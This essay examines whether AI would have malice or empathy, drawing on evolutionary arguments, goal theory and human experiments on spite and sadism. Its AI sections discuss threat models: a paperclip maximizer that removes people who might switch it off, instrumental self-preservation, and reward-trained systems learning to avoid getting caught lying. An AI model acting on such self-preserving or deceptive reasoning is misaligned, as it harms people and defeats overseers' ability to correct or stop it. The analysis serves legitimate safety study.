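# Malice and Empathy in Humans and Artificial Intelligence

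## The question and the ideas it rests on

Malice is wanting others to come to harm for its own sake. Empathy is used more loosely, both for working out what another person thinks and feels and for feeling something like it oneself. Humans have both, though the amounts vary widely from person to person, and evolutionary accounts trace both to pressures on our ancestors. Artificial intelligence has no such ancestry, and since the early 2000s philosophers and computer scientists have argued over which human motives, if any, it would share. Much of that argument concerns superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field.

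Whether an AI would be malicious involves two questions: whether it would want to hurt people, and whether anything in it would hold it back from hurting them. In everyday life people treat these as one question, because someone who bears others no ill will usually has some fellow feeling for them too. A machine can lack both ill will and fellow feeling. An AI with no wish to hurt anyone might still flatten an inhabited valley to build on it, if its plans gave no weight to the inhabitants.

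### Two arguments with one shape

Evolution supplies a common answer to each question. The argument about malice runs:

1. Malice is an evolved trait.
2. AI did not evolve.
3. Therefore an AI has no malice by default.

The argument about empathy runs:

1. Empathy is an evolved trait.
2. AI did not evolve.
3. Therefore an AI has no empathy by default.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made an argument similar to the malice argument, but about the drive to dominate, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank, so people now confuse being intelligent with wanting to rule. AI systems, they argued, never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made the empathy argument in *Sympathetic Minds*.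 He argued that sympathy probably began with care for relatives and spread to allies who traded favours, and that an AI with a different origin could predict people well without it. Zador and LeCun were reassured by nearly the same premise that alarmed Yudkowsky.

Anyone who accepts one of these arguments because AI did not evolve needs a reason to reject the other. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, makes a similar point against early work on "friendly" AI. It responds to the hope for machines free of human pride, greed and hatred by arguing that a machine without longings of its own would also lack what sympathy requires. There are reasons to treat the two traits differently. For example, Beren Millidge suggests in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a rudimentary empathy could arise as a side effect of ordinary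 learning, without a special evolved mechanism. If so, the empathy argument's first premise is false, but the malice argument survives. Other researchers dispute the suggestion, but it is the kind of reason needed to accept one argument and reject the other.

As they stand, both arguments would also imply that AI lacks intelligence. Intelligence is an evolved trait too (Zador and LeCun class it with horns and sharp claws), yet AI systems have plenty of it. The arguments need the further premise that a trait built by natural selection will be missing from anything natural selection did not build, unless some other process puts it there. Engineers put intelligence into AI on purpose. The fact that AI did not evolve cannot settle whether something in the making of an AI also puts malice or empathy there, on purpose or by accident. That depends on how people make AI.

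### How selection can produce kindness

Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich restate them in *The Selfish Machine?*. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. The animal need not want offspring or know anything about them. A hungry fox wants the rabbit, and wanting rabbits helped its ancestors leave more offspring. Some traits are instead by-products, like the redness of blood, which results from the chemistry of carrying oxygen. Malice might also be a by-product, but that would not weaken the malice argument much, because a by-product still depends on the evolved machinery that produces it.

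Competition of this kind looks like a poor source of kindness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when it can be one. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread even if the help is costly, because the relative may carry a copy of the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that the two share the gene by common descent; *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* the cost to the helper, both in numbers of offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. If a sibling has three more offspring because of the help and the helper has one fewer, then *rB* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours helping. For a first cousin, *r* is 0.125 and *rB* is only 0.375, so selection works against the same help.

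Animals act on feelings rather than doing this sum, and selection shaped those feelings to roughly match the answer in the environment where they evolved. Reciprocity extends altruism beyond kin, as among the vampire bats that Yudkowsky mentions, which feed one another blood and get fed in return. Altruism therefore evolves only under certain conditions, which do not obviously hold for software.

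Not everyone accepts the second premise, that AI did not evolve. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that this satisfies the minimal definition, but they compare the process to the breeding of domestic animals, in which a breeder with foresight can select for docility. The premise is therefore safest when narrowed to the claim that AI did not undergo the blind selection that produced human motives.

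### Goals, means and paperclips

Philosophers distinguish terminal goals (Bostrom prefers "final goals"), which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with something else. If someone saves money to fly home and see a sister, the money is an instrumental goal, and the sister's company may be a terminal one. Malice, by definition, involves a terminal goal, so harm that an agent does purely as a means is not malice, however terrible it is.

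When writers say that an AI has a goal or wants something, they are not assuming that it has feelings. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it picks moves that lead to a win whatever its opponent tries.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's early version, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in designing its goals, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer, they stir no emotion. Removing people would serve the machine's goal because they use land, energy and matter that the factories need, and because they might switch it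 off. The machine would need no hatred to do this, since the harm results from its lack of concern for people.

The example rests on two claims that Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost every final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it avoids a truck in the street because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were crushed. Bostrom warns against thinking of such goals as urges,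 since filing a tax return is a useful means to most people's ends but nobody would normally call it a drive.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the forecast that real AI systems will chase one aim without limit misdescribes intelligence. She points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources to make sure of getting it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry adds, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, that designers can and should give AI systems goals that hold only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. These are serious objections to the forecast, but an agent can still do lethal harm without malice. Even a sound argument that AI lacks malice would therefore not show that AI is safe.

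### How training shapes an AI

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Over many rounds, the system can become very skilled at whatever the function measures, which may differ from what its designers intended. Natural selection is loosely similar, with surviving offspring as the score, but designers can reward anything they manage to express in a reward function, which in principle includes hurting others or helping them.

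Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that algorithms built to maximize an objective by any available means turn mild objectives into ruthless ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying," and an AI told to value human happiness might drug people by force. Byrnes grants that humans also learn partly through reward, but he thinks evolution gave them social instincts that restrain this ruthlessness.

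Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin differently. In a stage called pretraining, developers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, that is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. To predict the next line of a malicious letter or a condolence note, the network has to learn a good deal about spite and grief.

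After pretraining, developers fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. They usually also apply reinforcement learning, using scores from human ratings or automatic checks. Byrnes holds that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating people during pretraining, and for that reason does not expect today's models to be ruthless by default. A reader replying to his post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that this should reduce confidence in his view.

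### Two meanings of "by default"

Both evolutionary arguments end with the words "by default", which roughly means without a specific effort to bring about something else. In a summary of the case for worry reproduced by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that advanced AI "by default does things we regard as harmful." There are two candidates for what this default is a default of.

The question rests partly on Bostrom's picture of a space containing every mind that could exist, in which all human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours there. Other possible minds want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. In this space, malice and concern seem about equally unusual, because each requires a goal about how others fare, whether badly or well. Most conceivable goals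 don't refer to anyone, so indifference is the default.

Nobody picks minds out of that space at random. "Most possible minds" has no clear meaning without some way of counting them, and the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Byrnes, who is far from an optimist, makes the same objection in a dialogue, answering a question about a random mind by asking how anyone would pick one.

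"Default" could also mean what present methods would produce if developers made no special effort over the trait. This reading is more useful for prediction, and it makes the answer depend on the method. An agent trained purely on reward might have different defaults from a network trained to predict human writing. This reading also weakens both evolutionary arguments. A language model did not evolve, but the people who wrote its training text did, and their writing contains both cruelty and kindness. By imitating it, a model could acquire malice or empathy, or at least the behaviour that goes with them.

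That does not make a human result likely. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, stresses that natural selection had to work through a small number of genes, while gradient descent can encode huge numbers of conversational patterns, so the two may solve the same problem differently. A network might learn to produce comforting sentences in a way that has little to do with how a person comes to comfort a friend.

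### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

Anthropomorphism is the error of assuming that a non-human thing has a human mind. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women, as though aliens would be attracted to humans. People make the same mistake about AI when they predict that it will resent its unpaid labour and take revenge. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It, expects AI to be deadly but rejects this prediction, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that underlies vengefulness in humans. It would be just as mistaken to predict that a clever AI will be kind because clever people often seem kind.

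The opposite error is to assume that an AI, being a machine, must be rigid and unable to understand what people mean, like a runaway lawnmower. A capable AI may understand exactly what its operators wanted, whether or not it gives their wishes any weight. In 1989, Garry Kasparov called the idea of a computer chess champion ridiculous because machines lack intuition and imagination. Eight years later, IBM's Deep Blue defeated him when he was world champion. A human player with no love of chess and no desire to prove himself would probably have given up the game. Deep Blue had neither motive and won by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

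## What malice is, as distinct from indifference, spite and revenge

An indifferent agent gives another's welfare no weight, for or against. Deep Blue was indifferent to Kasparov in this sense. However much losing hurt him, the program was not trying to hurt him, and it would have chosen the same moves against an opponent who enjoyed losing. A malicious agent has another's harm as a terminal goal, meaning it would still want the harm if nothing further came of it.

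In 1840, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer traced human conduct to compassion, which seeks another's well-being, egoism, which seeks one's own, and malice, which seeks another's misfortune. *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2025) quotes his maxim for egoism, "Help no one; rather harm everyone if it brings you advantage", and his maxim for malice, "Harm everyone to the extent that you can". It illustrates the difference with the film *Reservoir Dogs*, in which two robbers shoot their way out of a failed heist, while a colleague tortures a captured policeman for fun after telling him that he doesn't want information. The two robbers would have had no reason to shoot if the street had been empty, but the torturer's aim was to hurt someone.

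One objection is that malicious people enjoy hurting others, so their real goal is pleasure and malice is just selfishness. Hassan replies with an argument that Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English moralist, used to defend the view that kindness is real. Helping someone gives pleasure only to a person who already cares about them, so the pleasure is a by-product of getting what the helper wanted. In the same way, hurting someone pleases only a person who already wants them hurt. I think this argument works for most cases but not quite all.

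Someone might enjoy screams the way other people enjoy music, and be just as happy with a recording. Such a person is dangerous where there are no recordings, but they want only the sound.

Malice also differs from the desire to do wrong for its own sake, because malice is aimed at someone. Kant thought that only a devil could have such a desire, but Augustine confessed to stealing pears just because it was wrong, and their owner hardly mattered to him.

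### Sadism, spite and malevolence

Sadism is wanting another to suffer for its own sake. It doesn't require enjoyment, since someone can want an enemy to suffer, arrange it, and feel only that things are now as they should be. Psychologists often include enjoyment in the definition, however. *What is malevolence?*, a 2024 essay on dark personality traits, quotes one version as "the tendency to enjoy causing, or simply observing, others' suffering". Malice is a little broader than sadism because it includes wanting harms that cause no suffering. Killing a sleeping man painlessly, just to deprive him of the rest of his life, is malicious but not sadistic.

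*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Spite in this sense concerns the other agent's preferences, and satisfying those usually, but not always, makes the agent better off. A man who promised to scatter a rival's ashes at sea and instead tips them into a landfill, purely to thwart him, is spiteful but not sadistic, because the rival can no longer suffer. Someone who keeps an alcoholic supplied with drink in the hope of ruining him is malicious even though he gives the alcoholic what he wants.

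Researchers who run experiments on spite often add that the spiteful person must lose something too. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for behaviour in which both sides lose something and the harm is an end in itself. The paper sets aside what biologists call evolutionary spite, where an animal harms non-relatives in a way that benefits its own relatives. It notes that examples of evolutionary spite are extremely rare, partly because it is hard to rule out that the harm later benefits the animal itself.

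Malevolence is a much wider term than malice. *What is malevolence?* defines it as "a tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being". Because this definition includes failing to value well-being, a machine that gives human welfare no weight is malevolent, even though it has no malice on the narrow definition. The paperclip maximizer is therefore more malevolent than almost any person, since most people care about at least a few others, but less malicious than anyone who has ever wished harm on a rival.

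The wide definition suits the essay's purpose of judging who would be dangerous in control of powerful AI, since both callous and cruel people would be. It distantly resembles the view of the Neoplatonists and Augustine that evil is only a lack of goodness, as disease is a lack of health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) presents critics' objection that a sadistic torturer not only lacks compassion but also desires her victims' suffering, and that this desire is more than the absence of something good.

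An indifferent agent stops doing harm when the harm is no longer useful to it, and it will stop sooner in exchange for something else it wants. A malicious agent has a reason to continue, and perhaps to keep its victims alive so that it can. The narrow definition of malice is therefore more useful for asking what an AI would do to people and how anyone might prevent it.

### A weight on the other's payoff

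A simple formula puts concern, indifference and spite on one scale:

*U* = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff

The agent picks the option with the highest *U*. The agent has some concern for the other if *a* is above zero and is indifferent if *a* is zero. If *a* is below zero, the agent is spiteful, or malicious if the payoffs measure welfare rather than satisfied preferences. An agent with *a* = −0.5 would give up as much as half a point of its own to make the other lose one point.

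Macé and colleagues worry that spite makes destructive conflict more likely. Under the formula, the more spiteful an agent is, the less it loses from a fight that harms both sides. If each side loses 5, an indifferent agent counts the fight as a loss of 5. An agent with *a* = −0.5 counts the other side's loss as a gain of 2.5, so its overall loss is only 2.5. At *a* = −1, its overall loss is zero.

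Suppose an agent must choose among three options. P gives the agent and the other party 10 each, Q gives the agent 11 and the other party 2, and R gives the agent 8 and the other party nothing. The table shows *U* for four agents.

| Option | Own, other | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0 | *a* = −1 | *a* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10 | **15** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Q | 11, 2 | 12 | **11** | **9** | 7 |
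| R | 8, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

If the agent moves from Q to P, it loses 1 and the other gains 8, so the move is worth making only if *a* is above 0.125. If it moves from Q to R, it loses 3 and the other loses 2, which is worth it only if *a* is below −1.5. Agents with *a* between these values all choose Q, so an observer could not tell from their choices whether they are indifferent (*a* = 0), faintly kind (*a* = 0.1), or value the other's loss as highly as their own gain (*a* = −1).

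Other sets of options reveal more. Watson and colleagues let people earn points in a game and then spend up to 10 of them to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score, by three points for each point spent. By the formula, lowering the score makes sense only if *a* is below −1/3, and raising it only if *a* is above 1/3. The participants knew that the partner could not respond, which removed deterrence as a motive. Letting people do the same harm with fewer points would expose weaker malice. But if it took no points, an indifferent person would have no reason to avoid it and might do it out of boredom.

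A single number is also too crude to describe real agents. Macé and colleagues distinguish a general wish to frustrate others from vengefulness and from spite toward a particular group. A woman's *a* might be high for her daughter, close to zero for a stranger in another country and negative for her former husband. The number doesn't show an agent's motive either. In a contest where only the margin of victory counts, a player who only wants to win will behave as though *a* were −1.

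### Testing the definition on hard cases

It therefore helps to ask how an agent would react if nobody were harmed and everything else stayed the same. Hassan gives an example based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a "learner" increasingly painful electric shocks. An egoist and a malicious person might both obey, the egoist because he doesn't care about the pain and the malicious person because he enjoys it. Then they discover that the learner was an actor and felt nothing. This makes no difference to the egoist, but the malicious person is disappointed.

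A torturer who works only for pay isn't malicious. He intends the pain because his wages depend on it, but he would not be disappointed if his victim felt none, as long as he was still paid, and he would take the same wages for harmless work. He may become malicious, though. Hassan suggests that a habit of hurting others can gradually produce a taste for cruelty itself.

**An avenger who thinks the suffering is deserved** is harder to classify. If he only wants to prevent another offence, the harm is a means to that end. Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference between punishment and spite with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did it when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it, which looks like spite.

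An avenger who wants the offender to suffer even if it will deter nobody is malicious by the narrow definition, though only toward one person and only while he believes that person guilty. Macé and colleagues count this as a form of spite. His preference can be terminal even if it depends on that belief and he describes what he wants as justice, just as a man may love a friend only because he believes her to be honest and still want her happiness for her own sake. The definition applies whether or not the avenger is right about what the offender deserves. Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, holds similarly that calling someone cruel does not depend on judging the act wrong. Here the definition departs from ordinary speech, since few people would call a father malicious for wanting his daughter's killer to suffer.

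A bargainer who carries out a costly threat may be protecting her reputation, so that the next person gives in. She may have bound herself in advance with a contract that triggers the penalty automatically, in which case she would be relieved if the penalty failed. Or she may want to hurt the person who refused her. Macé and colleagues point out that such a desire can work as a commitment device, because people tend to give in to someone they believe will accept heavy losses in a fight. A bargainer who acquired the desire for this reason is still malicious, just as a fox really does want rabbits even though the desire evolved because it helps foxes reproduce.

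The paperclip maximizer has no preference about people. If they left for another galaxy and posed no further threat to its factories, it would lose nothing by letting them go. Its nearest human counterpart is a driver described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who routinely runs down pedestrians out of indifference and feels nothing. The driver seems to be an evil person, which suggests that evil does not require malice. Hannah Arendt came to a related conclusion about Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi camps. She attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness" rather than monstrous motives, though others have disputed this. Philosophers also disagree about whether evil requires malice in general. John Kekes ties evil to malevolence, while Claudia Card defines evils as foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from inexcusable wrongs, whatever the motive.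 Someone could therefore call the paperclip maximizer evil without calling it malicious. They would also have to show that it is a moral agent, because causing great harm, as a hurricane does, is not enough to make something evil.

**A language model playing a villain** writes the words of someone who wants to do harm. The wish belongs to the character, as Iago's malice belongs to Iago and not to the actor, and the same model will write a saint if the user asks for one. The case is less clear when a model stays in character while taking actions such as sending emails, because the person who opens the email is real. If the model kept choosing harmful actions after the story ended, and did so at the expense of the user's task, it would be hard to keep calling the malice a performance. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

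### Whether malice needs feeling

A chess program can be said to want to win without feeling anything, and malice without feeling is possible in the same sense. If a system reliably picks the options that leave a certain person worse off, gives up other goals to do so, and changes its tactics when the person escapes, then it prefers that the person be harmed, whether or not it is conscious.

Debates about evil offer some support for separating a preference for others' suffering from pleasure in it. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that evil acts are wrong acts that give their doer pleasure. His critics object that a serial killer who tortures his victims without enjoying it seems no less evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also describes the reverse case, a man who can't help feeling pleasure at other people's pain and is horrified by his pleasure. He deserves pity more than condemnation.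 He has a feeling that often accompanies malice, but he doesn't want anyone to suffer.

Some accounts of cruelty and malice require feeling. Statman understands cruelty as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering, so a machine without consciousness could not be cruel in that sense, even if it tried to hurt people. Schopenhauer went further and held that malicious people are in torment, which they relieve by making others suffer. If he was right, a machine that cannot suffer cannot be malicious.

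Hassan thinks Schopenhauer may have overreached in tracing malice to inner suffering, because cheerful sadists seem to exist. If a defender replies that they must be hiding their misery, no evidence could count against the theory. Another problem is that if the malicious person's aim is relief, malice is a kind of egoism, which is how the Schopenhauer scholar Julian Young reads part of the theory. On Hassan's own reading, people may first lash out to soothe themselves, but they become truly malicious when the other person's suffering becomes the goal and relief becomes a side effect. Inner suffering then explains how humans come to be malicious, but leaves open whether something else could become malicious in another way.

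Consciousness may still matter for whether a malicious machine deserves blame. It matters much less to the people the machine is trying to hurt.

### Whether malice needs an understanding of the victim

Malice requires some grasp of how the victim is doing, because an agent must estimate the other's payoff before it can multiply that payoff by *a*. Schopenhauer's egoist sees other people as tools or obstacles, but as Hassan explains, the malicious person and the compassionate person both take an interest in what others experience. Hassan concludes that malice involves cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks and feels without having to share it or care about it.

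The German philosopher Max Scheler had made a similar claim early in the twentieth century. Throop and Zahavi (2020), in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, report his view that cruelty presupposes empathy, and that a person can empathize with someone and remain indifferent to their plight. By empathy they mean directly perceiving another's experience in a face or a voice, which is narrower than cognitive empathy. Their example is an interrogator who uses a prisoner's slight changes of expression to find out what hurts most. Breithaupt (2019), in *The Dark Sides of Empathy*, also treats the ability to empathize as a prerequisite for deliberate humiliation and cruelty. Humiliation is especially demanding because the person doing it has to know what the victim is proud of.

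Cruder forms of malice require less understanding of the victim. Statman argues that cruel people need not properly understand their victims' moral standing. To want someone dead, an agent only needs to be able to tell the living from the dead. A heat-seeking missile can't do even this, because it will chase a flare as readily as an aircraft full of people. Cats are a harder case. Schopenhauer claimed that no animal tortures merely to torture, but Hassan remarks that anyone who has watched a cat may doubt it. Whether a cat is malicious depends on whether it would be just as content with a clockwork mouse.

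Malice can also rest on a mistaken belief. The malicious participant in the Milgram example had no victim, but he thought he did and wanted that victim to be in pain. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze argues that torturing a lifelike robot would be evil even if the torturer knew it was not conscious. Even if he is right, a torturer who knows there is nobody to hurt is not acting on a wish to hurt the robot, though he may be rehearsing what he would like to do to a person.

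Kindness depends on the same understanding, since people cannot reliably comfort someone whose distress they do not notice. Getting better at predicting people's feelings therefore makes an AI more capable of both cruelty and kindness, without giving it a motive for either.

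## How common malice is among humans and what produces it

### What people admit to

The largest public collection of answers about wanting to hurt people comes from more than 37,000 people in over thirty countries, who completed a questionnaire of sixteen statements. *What is malevolence?* gives the figures for individual statements. About one in six respondents agreed (10.3%) or strongly agreed (6.4%) that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked then got two. On the scale from the previous section, that trade is worth making only if *a* is below −0.5 for the disliked person.

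These figures cover people who want to hurt somebody in particular, and far fewer may want to hurt strangers. A woman could agree with both statements while thinking of a violent former husband and wishing everyone else well. Agreeing to go to hell is also little sacrifice for anyone who doesn't believe in it. The essay suggests that perhaps 4% of respondents were not serious, but that more people probably hid such wishes than invented them. The percentages are also not adjusted for how well the respondents represent their countries. In the Socio-Economic Panel, a large German household survey, about 12% of respondents in 2021 said that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

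People who agree with one statement of this kind tend to agree with others. Scores for psychopathy, narcissism, sadism, spitefulness and several similar traits are also positively correlated. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, attribute this to a single underlying disposition, which they call D. Psychologists similarly use a general factor of intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. D is defined as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", along with beliefs that justify doing so. Only malevolently provoking disutility is malice, so someone can score high by being callous and greedy without wishing harm on anyone.

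Moshagen and colleagues used answers from more than 165,000 people to build their questionnaires. Most of them had come across D in the media and visited a website to find out their own score. Because they were not a random sample, their scores can't show how common high D is in the population. This is less of a problem for the finding that the traits go together, which the researchers also checked in smaller samples of paid participants.

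Another objection, reported by Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019), is that the best-known dark traits share little more than low honesty-humility, a trait personality researchers were already measuring. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues reply that D is not the same as low honesty-humility.

### Destroying other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested whether people would spend their own money to destroy other people's. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four at screened-off computers. The players won money by betting, and two in each group received extra money just because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money this way, yet 62.5% of the players did it, and the average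 player lost nearly half of what they had earned. Raising the price did not noticeably reduce the number of people who destroyed money.

Pure malice is only one explanation. Players who had missed out on the extra money seemed to target it more than winnings from bets, which suggests that they resented the unfairness. Some of the favoured players expected an attack, and one wrote afterwards, "So I fried them first". Zizzo and Oswald accept that such expectations complicate their results. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo therefore had the computer carry out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player. A player whose decisions counted had nothing to fear from the others, but almost half of the participants still chose to destroy money. Fear of attack cannot explain that, though envy or a sense of unfairness might.

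Later experiments found much less spite. Watson and colleagues had expected between 10% and 40% of their 346 online participants to pay to lower a stranger's score. Only 8.4% did so, while 66.5% paid to raise it and the rest left it alone. The researchers suspect that earlier experiments inflated the rate by letting people choose only between doing harm and doing nothing. Even 8.4% may be too high. Sixteen of the spiteful participants answered a follow-up question about what they had done, and only nine correctly said they had lowered the score. The others may have misunderstood the game or been embarrassed.

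| Experiment | Participants | Price of destroying one unit | Could players give instead? | Did some players get an unearned advantage? | Share who destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 116 | 0.02 to 0.25 | No | Yes | 62.5% |
| Watson and colleagues | 346 | 0.33 | Yes | No | 8.4% |
| Staněk and colleagues, basic game | 300 | 0 | No | No | 8.6% |

The last row shows the most informative of these experiments, from *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025), which tested students in the Czech Republic. These players could not give money either, and the rate was still low, so being unable to give probably doesn't fully explain the earlier results. The unearned advantage seems a better explanation, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

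Staněk and colleagues also asked each player to make further choices. Would they destroy a partner's money if the partner had chosen to destroy money, and if the partner had not? Would they do it to someone richer who had no say in the game? The answers sorted the players into types:

- 45.3% never destroyed anything.
- 45% did it only in return for the same treatment.
- 6% did it to even out the money.
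- 1.7%, or five people out of 300, did it every time.

The remaining 2% were inconsistent. Some of the five may not have been malicious, because the study's spiteful type includes people who just want to finish ahead.

The researchers don't regard the 45% as antisocial, since these people leave peaceful partners alone. But many of them probably were malicious under the narrow definition. They would never knowingly meet the partner again, so destroying the partner's money could not teach the partner a lesson or protect them from another attack. They seem to have wanted someone who had behaved badly to lose money, though perhaps only weakly, because destroying it cost them nothing. Unprovoked malice therefore seems rare, but malice toward people who have done something wrong is common.

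### Sadism in the laboratory

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for people who enjoy doing harm by asking 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning toilets, or enduring painful ice water. The bugs had names, including Muffin and Tootsie, and a hidden barrier kept them away from the blades. Of the students, 26.8% chose to kill the bugs and another 26.8% chose to help kill them.

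The quarter of students who chose to kill bugs were not necessarily sadists, since no pleasant job was available and plenty of people kill insects at home without enjoying it. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing, and among the high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did something else. But the link between sadism and choice of job was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs.

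In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who was supposedly in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, and the opponent always declined to. Students with high sadism or psychopathy scores gave stronger blasts. Some of the students had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. This conclusion is based on 39 students and a *p*-value of 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

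Later work supports the idea that some people enjoy cruelty, but it makes sadism look less like a fixed and separate trait. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, by Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues, reports nine studies that link sadistic behaviour to boredom. In one of them, described in the magazine The Psychologist, 129 people each sat in a cubicle with three named maggots and a coffee grinder, and watched either a 20-minute film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. According to the Irish newspaper The Southern Star, 13 people used the grinder, 12 of them from the waterfall group. In 2023, Blötner and Mokros argued that questionnaires for everyday sadism and for psychopathy measure the same thing. FORRT's replication database lists a successful replication from 2024 in its entry *The next distinction without a difference*. If Blötner and Mokros are right,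 a high sadism score may not distinguish someone who wants others to suffer from someone who doesn't care whether they do.

### What evolution could have selected

Revenge has the simplest evolutionary explanation. An animal that retaliates is a less attractive target. But retaliation is dangerous and can't undo the original injury, so an animal that weighed each case separately would often choose not to retaliate. Its rivals could take advantage of that. An animal that wants to hurt whoever hurt it avoids this problem. Such a desire would also explain why people retaliate in anonymous one-off games, where there is nobody to deter.

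Dominance is different, because it usually doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone. High rank can bring mates and food, and the winner gets these even if the rival backs down without a fight. Malice becomes useful when success depends on doing better than a few close competitors. If two males are competing for one territory, an attack that harms the attacker by 1 and the rival by 3 puts the attacker ahead by 2 relative to the rival. With a thousand competitors, the same attack mostly helps the other 998, who gain from the rival's injury without being harmed themselves. Watson and colleagues list intense local competition among the possible origins of human spite, and suggest it could also be a by-product of punishment.

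Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection can also favor an animal that harms others at a lasting cost to its own reproduction. A harmful act makes *B* negative, so *rB* can exceed the cost only if *r* is negative too. Although a probability can't be negative, *r* can be, because biologists measure relatedness against the population average. It is below zero when the victim is less likely than average to carry the gene. Harming such a victim leaves more room for animals that carry it.

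In a population of *N* animals with no special family ties, an animal's average relatedness to the others is −1/(*N* − 1). Natural selection then favors harming another animal only if the victim loses more than *N* − 1 times what the attacker loses. With 11 animals, the victim has to lose more than ten times as much, and with 1,001, more than a thousand times as much. This is one reason convincing examples of such harm are so rare. The best known include certain parasitic wasps whose larvae grow inside a caterpillar. Some of these larvae are sterile soldiers, which kill less related larvae that compete with the soldiers' siblings for food.

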